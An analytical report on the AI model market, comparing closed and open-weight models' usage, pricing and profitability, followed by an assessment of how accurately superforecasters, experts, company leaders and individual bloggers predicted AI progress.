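Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns that Vercel's gateway isn't the whole market. Vercel's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than most. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, ignoring any discounts. Still, OpenRouter, a similar marketplace, shows the same pattern. Closed models had about 70 per cent of use there in a study from late 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. By mid-July 2026 the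 five most-used models were all Chinese, Fortune (2026) reported.

Closed models can lose share and still be used much more. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion in the year to November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Even if closed models' share had fallen from 70 to 30 per cent over that year, their use would have grown about twentyfold.

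Open models' lead in image generation, which Sernau cited as a precedent, has also reversed, at least among paying developers. In July, two closed models, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT Image, produced 87 per cent of the images generated through Vercel's gateway.

### A lead that keeps changing hands

At least three companies have had the strongest model since GPT-4 came out. Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI in mid-2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI regained it that September with o1. Google arguably took it with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic had it again in December 2026. The lead changed at least four times in under four years, though other tests would give a different count.

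All three companies are American. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The leading group has therefore changed much less than the ranking within it.

Customers switch to new models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models on Vercel's gateway now have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. In June 2026 an export-control order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. When it returned, daily use went back almost exactly to its old level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before.

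### Why a few months are worth paying for

A small difference in reliability can justify a large difference in price. Suppose the best closed model does a task for $3 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while an open model charges $0.30 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. (The prices are realistic, but the success rates are invented.) If each failure costs $50 of an engineer's time, the expected costs are:

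closed: $3 + 0.1 × $50 = $8.00

open: $0.30 + 0.2 × $50 = $10.30

If a failure costs only $10, the closed model's expected cost is $4.00 and the open model's is $2.30. The two are equal when a failure costs $27. A customer should therefore buy both models if failures cost more than $27 on some tasks and less on others, and Vercel's data largely fit that pattern. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens in July, but Anthropic collected more than 80 per cent of the money.

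Customers also pay for service. The models in Sernau's memo could fairly be called "free" because people could run them on a laptop. Kimi K3 is far larger and needs a rack of expensive chips, so most users have to pay someone to run it. They then choose between a cheaper service and a more expensive one, and may well prefer the company that built the model and can support it.

Integration, meaning the tools and working habits that customers build around a model, probably also helps the leading companies. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has become the company's fastest-growing product. But there is little evidence that integration keeps customers from leaving. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, and three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July.

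### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics doubt that revenue earned this way will last or turn into profit. Altman and Amodei have argued that each model earns back its development cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next one. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months in 2025. In that time the company took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve users. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30 per cent, compared with 60 to 80 per cent for a typical software company. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At $0.5 billion a month, gross profit from GPT-5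 would have taken ten months to cover that spending.

Sevilla and colleagues compare a frontier model to infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. They don't conclude that building one is a bad investment, since the research also helps later models and investors often accept early losses from a fast-growing company. The ten months are only a rough guide, because it is hard to say which research belongs to which model.

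Anthropic has since done better than its own forecasts. In 2024 its gross margin was −94 per cent, and it later projected revenue of $70 billion and a margin of 77 per cent by 2028, The Decoder reported. By September 2026 its annualised revenue had nearly reached $70 billion, and Rhodium put its margin at about 65 per cent. It made an adjusted operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, which also reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic's profit is an adjusted figure for only one quarter, but it shows that a leading developer can cover its costs while still spending heavily on the next model.

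The other worry is that customers will stop paying the premium. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 per cent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 per cent. Matt Rogers, head of the appliance maker Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Anthropic's revenue was then on track for nearly $50 billion a year, and it has grown since. The worry has more support in the case of OpenAI, which was reportedly missing its internal revenue targets at the time.

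The sceptics are right that little prevents customers from leaving. The leaders can charge a premium only as long as they keep releasing models that can do valuable work cheap models can't. If their progress slowed for a year, open models would probably catch up on most paid work, and much of the premium would disappear.

### Who pays for open models?

Investors have paid for many of the recent releases. Z.ai and MiniMax lost more than $10 for every $1 of revenue before they went public, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026.

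State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI, although much of their money goes to chips and servers. The Chinese government has its own reason to welcome open models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that open models let factories and logistics companies adopt AI cheaply, which strengthens Chinese manufacturing. Alibaba can also recover some of its costs because people who use open models often rent computers from Alibaba to run them.

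A company that sells only models has no such second business. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model on OpenRouter at half price. Within a day 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by 15 September 26 were, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. Total use of the model had grown by 17 per cent, but Z.ai's share of it had fallen from 88 to 22 per cent, so Z.ai's traffic was down by about 70 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

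Developers are trying to get some of that money back. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30 per cent of what the large American cloud companies earn from K3. As 张 explains, such a licence may be hard to enforce, partly because American copyright usually requires a human author, but an automated process produces the weights. Amazon has nevertheless agreed to share revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai.

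### Why some developers closed their models

The GLM 5.3 Flash episode suggests why a developer might keep its best model closed, or at least delay publishing the weights. Moonshot was the only seller of Kimi K3 for 11 days. Z.ai now has more to lose from publishing weights than it used to. In 2025 it earned 74 per cent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, where outside hosts did not compete with it directly. By the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 13.5 per cent, and Z.ai was relying much more on selling access online.

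Alibaba has published many Qwen models but offered its flagship Qwen3-Max only through its own services. Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark counts most against the prediction by Sernau, who had called Meta the "one clear winner" of the open-model boom because he expected it to benefit from the free labour of everyone who improved LLaMA. But outsiders had no reason to stay with one company's models. The investor Tunguz describes the lead among open models passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and then changing again. Once developers had moved to other models, Meta got less free help in return for the money it spent on training. That and the prospect of selling access to its models probably contributed to its decision.

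### What became of the two forecasts

The memo's business forecast was wrong on its main point. Customers pay the two leading closed developers more than $100 billion a year, although free alternatives are only months behind. Sernau's forecast applied only if the free models were "comparable in quality", and where they are, he was largely right. Customers who can use a cheap model have switched quickly, and prices in that part of the market have collapsed. He was also right that technical secrets give little lasting protection. But he wrongly assumed that a leader whose methods leak has nothing left to sell, when it can keep selling the next improvement before others copy it.

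Anthropic's claim can't be judged yet, because "subsequent cycles" means the models after those of 2026. The claim is about "companies", so it doesn't require a single winner. American developers' advantage in revenue and computing fits the expected loop, but the capability gap so far does not. Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1 in 64 days, and the time open models need to catch up has not grown as the leaders have become richer. If the lag is still a few months at the end of 2028, after at least one more generation of models, the claim will have been wrong.

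## Which forecasters came closest, and how did they reason?

People who worked in AI predicted what models would be able to do more accurately than superforecasters did. Company leaders may have been more accurate still, though the dates they gave were usually too early. The best 2022 data on forecasters who answered the same questions come from a tournament about threats to humanity.

### The 2022 tournament

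The $35 million forecast for the largest training run came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert one. After debating, participants could revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

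By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
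| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored. The experts' probability was almost four times as high as the superforecasters', but their score is only slightly better because both probabilities were so far from 1. If no AI system had reached gold level, both groups would have scored under 0.01.

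The experts may have come closer on AI because they knew more about it, or because they expected faster change in general. The climate questions suggest that the second explanation is at least part of it, since experts expected faster change there too and were further off than superforecasters. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the outcome was 0.01 million.

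The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public who answered the same questions were far less accurate.

A smaller experiment found a clearer difference between forecasters on AI. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on the public forecasting website Metaculus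 were the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities best matched how often the predicted outcomes occurred. Few Metaculus users are AI researchers, but those who choose to answer its AI questions probably follow the subject closely.

### Why simple rules were hard to beat

The individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

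Suppose a tournament covers ten dramatic events and one of them happens. A forecaster who gives every event a 0 per cent chance gets an average Brier score of 0.10. One who gives each event a 30 per cent chance scores 0.13, which is worse, even though the first forecaster gave no chance to the event that happened. A forecaster who gives each event a 10 per cent chance scores 0.09, slightly better than the first.

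A forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong on the AI benchmarks. Trend extrapolation was also much too low on training costs, though it missed by less than the superforecasters did. The tournament's result is a good reason to start from a simple rule, but a different set of questions could easily have reversed the result.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that most people share, so it could not correct the forecasts about AI.

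### Todd's scoring of later forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several kinds of forecast with what had happened over a more recent period, the 18 months to October 2026. The forecasts included a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, Todd's own article from March 2025, and answers to a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. The panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

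Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, that experts underestimated it by less, and that company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. The table lists some of the largest misses.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
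| Length of task a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (surveyed researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two tests were more optimistic than most people's, so most people missed by even more. On the last question, Todd gave only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

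Todd gives two main reasons for these errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Second, Todd made an arithmetical mistake. When a test is still very hard for models, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20. A score that keeps doubling goes from 2 to 64 per cent in five steps, but someone who adds two points at each step would predict 12.

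The ranking is plausible, and it agrees with the tournament and with Steinhardt's experiment on superforecasters. But the timing of the exercise made underestimates easier to find, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low by July but can't prove too high until the year is over. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may well prove too high. Several of the misses also come from one surprise, the speed of progress in mathematics, so they are not independent. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

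Some people forecast 2025 well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey whose median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent by the end of that year, and the actual score was 40.7. The median was also about right on a test of AI research tasks and fairly close on two other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead, and they had fresh evidence of a faster trend because the starting score on FrontierMath had just jumped from 2 to 24 per cent when OpenAI announced o3.

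At least one well-known forecast overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes extremely rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Their original figure was an average over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions would have been 75 per cent, and the median 84 per cent. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

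### Lists that forecasters graded themselves

In October 2023, someone working at a robotics start-up posted *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023), a list of "mostly intuitive" guesses, and gave each a 40 to 70 per cent chance. In a review 15 months later, the author marked 13 as true or mostly true, six as false or mostly false and three as debatable.

Of the 22 predictions, 59 per cent were correct, well within the stated range. But eight of them looked less than three months ahead, and the author admitted that most of these were trivial. Of the 14 about 2024, 50 per cent were correct. A year later the author graded the 2024 predictions again and put three in a new category for false predictions that came true less than a year late. One of the three was that AI agents would usefully do basic tasks on computers, which the first review had called debatable.

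The list correctly predicted that open-weight models would match GPT-4 in 2024 and that developers would train more on model-written text. It wrongly predicted a model that would keep learning by itself after release, and it missed reasoning models completely. The author called missing reasoning models "by far the biggest omission". A true-or-false tally cannot count this omission, because there was no prediction to mark wrong.

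The list predicted that models in 2024 could "do pretty much any task when guided by a person", but would still make mistakes. In the first review, the forecaster judged this too vague to measure and wrote, "seriously, what was I thinking".

Two forecasters also reached different verdicts on the same facts, because only one had included the words "or equivalent" in the prediction. The October list predicted "GPT-5 or equivalent" in 2024, and its author marked this mostly true because the best models of late 2024 had improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5. *Grading my 2024 AI predictions* reviews a January 2024 list, which predicted that "GPT-5 or GPT-4.5" would appear and be noticeably better than GPT-4. Its author thought OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were about as capable as a GPT-4.5 should be, but marked the prediction unclear because neither had the right name.

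The January list was also right about an open model at GPT-4's level. Its author noticed that AI's abilities had grown quickly while the social effects, such as protests by artists, had come more slowly than expected.

### Turning a prediction round

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, scored himself more generously, claiming that all seven of his predictions for 2024 were right. At his request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion website LessWrong, graded them again.

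Habryka scored Marcus's predictions by writing down the opposite of each and judging which version fitted events better. For example, Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, so the opposite was fewer than seven or more than ten. Habryka counted over 20 and gave the prediction 0.35 of a point, because Marcus was at least right that such models would multiply. Price wars and the lack of a robust cure for hallucinations (models' confident false statements) each got a full point. "Very little moat for anyone" got 0.8, modest profits got 0.1, and "modest lasting corporate adoption" got nothing. Marcus's total was 3.25 out of seven.

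The sharpest disagreement was again about GPT-5. Marcus had predicted "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka scored this as false because reasoning models arrived in 2024 and were a massive advance. Marcus replied that GPT-5 was the explicit yardstick, that almost everyone had thought it was imminent, and that Habryka had given no credit for going against them. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76 per cent. It did not, which gave the market a Brier score of 0.58. Marcus clearly beat the crowd on GPT-5, but Habryka's reading of "no massive advance" seems better, as o1 and o3 changed how developers built models.

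Habryka's test is useful because the grader has to imagine what outcome would have made a prediction wrong. The grader can then quickly spot claims that no outcome could contradict, such as the headline that text "could run out as early as 2026".

The test penalises precise predictions, though. The opposite of "seven to ten models" covers every other number, so it will usually fit the outcome better even when the forecaster was skilful. The grader also chooses the opposite. For corporate adoption, Habryka set "modest" against "either very close to zero or among the fastest in American history", and Marcus objected that many companies had only tried AI without adopting it. The test could not settle their disagreement, which was about what counts as adoption.

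### Inside knowledge and reasons to sound bold

Company leaders know things that other forecasters have to guess. OpenAI's managers already knew what GPT-4 had cost to train when the superforecasters submitted their final figure. Leaders also set the budgets that outsiders are trying to predict, which is partly why Anthropic's plan to spend $1 billion was accurate.

They also have strong reasons to exaggerate. A commenter on Todd's article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that it is "their job to overhype" and considered their statements weak evidence, comparing them to cryptocurrency executives, who, the commenter said, nobody takes very seriously on the future of cryptocurrency. Tournament participants were instead rewarded for accuracy and had no product to promote.

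Todd suggests that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, it was safer to expect it in six to 18. This is a reasonable habit, but forecasters will look good if they have three times as long to be right. With that extension, Amodei's August 2023 forecast of a billion-dollar training run in 2024 would have until August 2027 to come true, and his forecast of $10 billion for 2025 would have until August 2030.

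Graders who keep to the original deadlines judge forecasts more harshly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted one as a hit. Amodei, Musk and Altman each had one of the four misses. Amodei's was that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. The site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five are far too few to estimate a success rate, but its results differ from Todd's mostly because it counts an event that arrives four months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly a success.

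A leader's interests can also favour pessimism. Altman had a commercial reason to tell small teams that competing with OpenAI was hopeless, and on the narrow reading his remark has held up. Amodei's forecast that a shortage of data would probably not stop progress would have pleased investors, and it has been right so far. An incentive is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it does not make a forecast false.

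### Did accuracy carry over from one subject to another?

Few people made checkable forecasts about several of the subjects that mattered in 2022 and 2023. The table below compares some who did. A dash means there is no comparable forecast to score.

| Forecaster | Models' abilities | Cost of the largest run | Limits on text | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | Far too low | Eleven times too low | – | – |
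| Epoch AI (2022–2023) | – | Close | Wrong date | – |
| Amodei (2023) | – | Up to twenty times too high | Right so far | – |
| *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* | About half right for 2024 | – | Right about synthetic text | Right about 2024 |

The superforecasters' predictions are the best evidence that errors in one forecast carry over to another. They underestimated both AI abilities and training costs, probably because they started both forecasts from published results.

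Forecasters who were accurate on one subject were not always accurate on another, and Epoch AI is the best evidence of this. Its analysts published a very good forecast of training costs and a bad date for the exhaustion of high-quality text within about three months of each other. Both groups of analysts distrusted their own assumptions, but only the cost forecast allowed for that doubt. Amodei, who had inside knowledge of both subjects, did badly on costs and well on data.

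In a discussion under the October 2023 list, one commenter wrote that text was running out and that training runs costing over $2 billion, which they expected within two to four years, would "devour the rest of it". Progress might then slow for years if no useful synthetic text appeared. Another commenter was sceptical, because models learned so inefficiently that there had to be room for improvement, and because a program could test generated text in fields such as coding. This reply was much closer to what happened. It did not depend on a forecast of spending, whereas the warning assumed training runs of a size that nobody is yet known to have reached.

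Skill at technical forecasts carries over even less well to politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The scenario correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents. It also put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nardo counts this as right, although it would be about four times too low if GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used ten times as much computation as GPT-4. But Kokotajlo also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would centralise its AI developers by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

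Nardo argues that forecasters did well on technical questions because they took steady exponential trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction, and that politics has no such trends. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100, so readers can't use their short-term scores to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.
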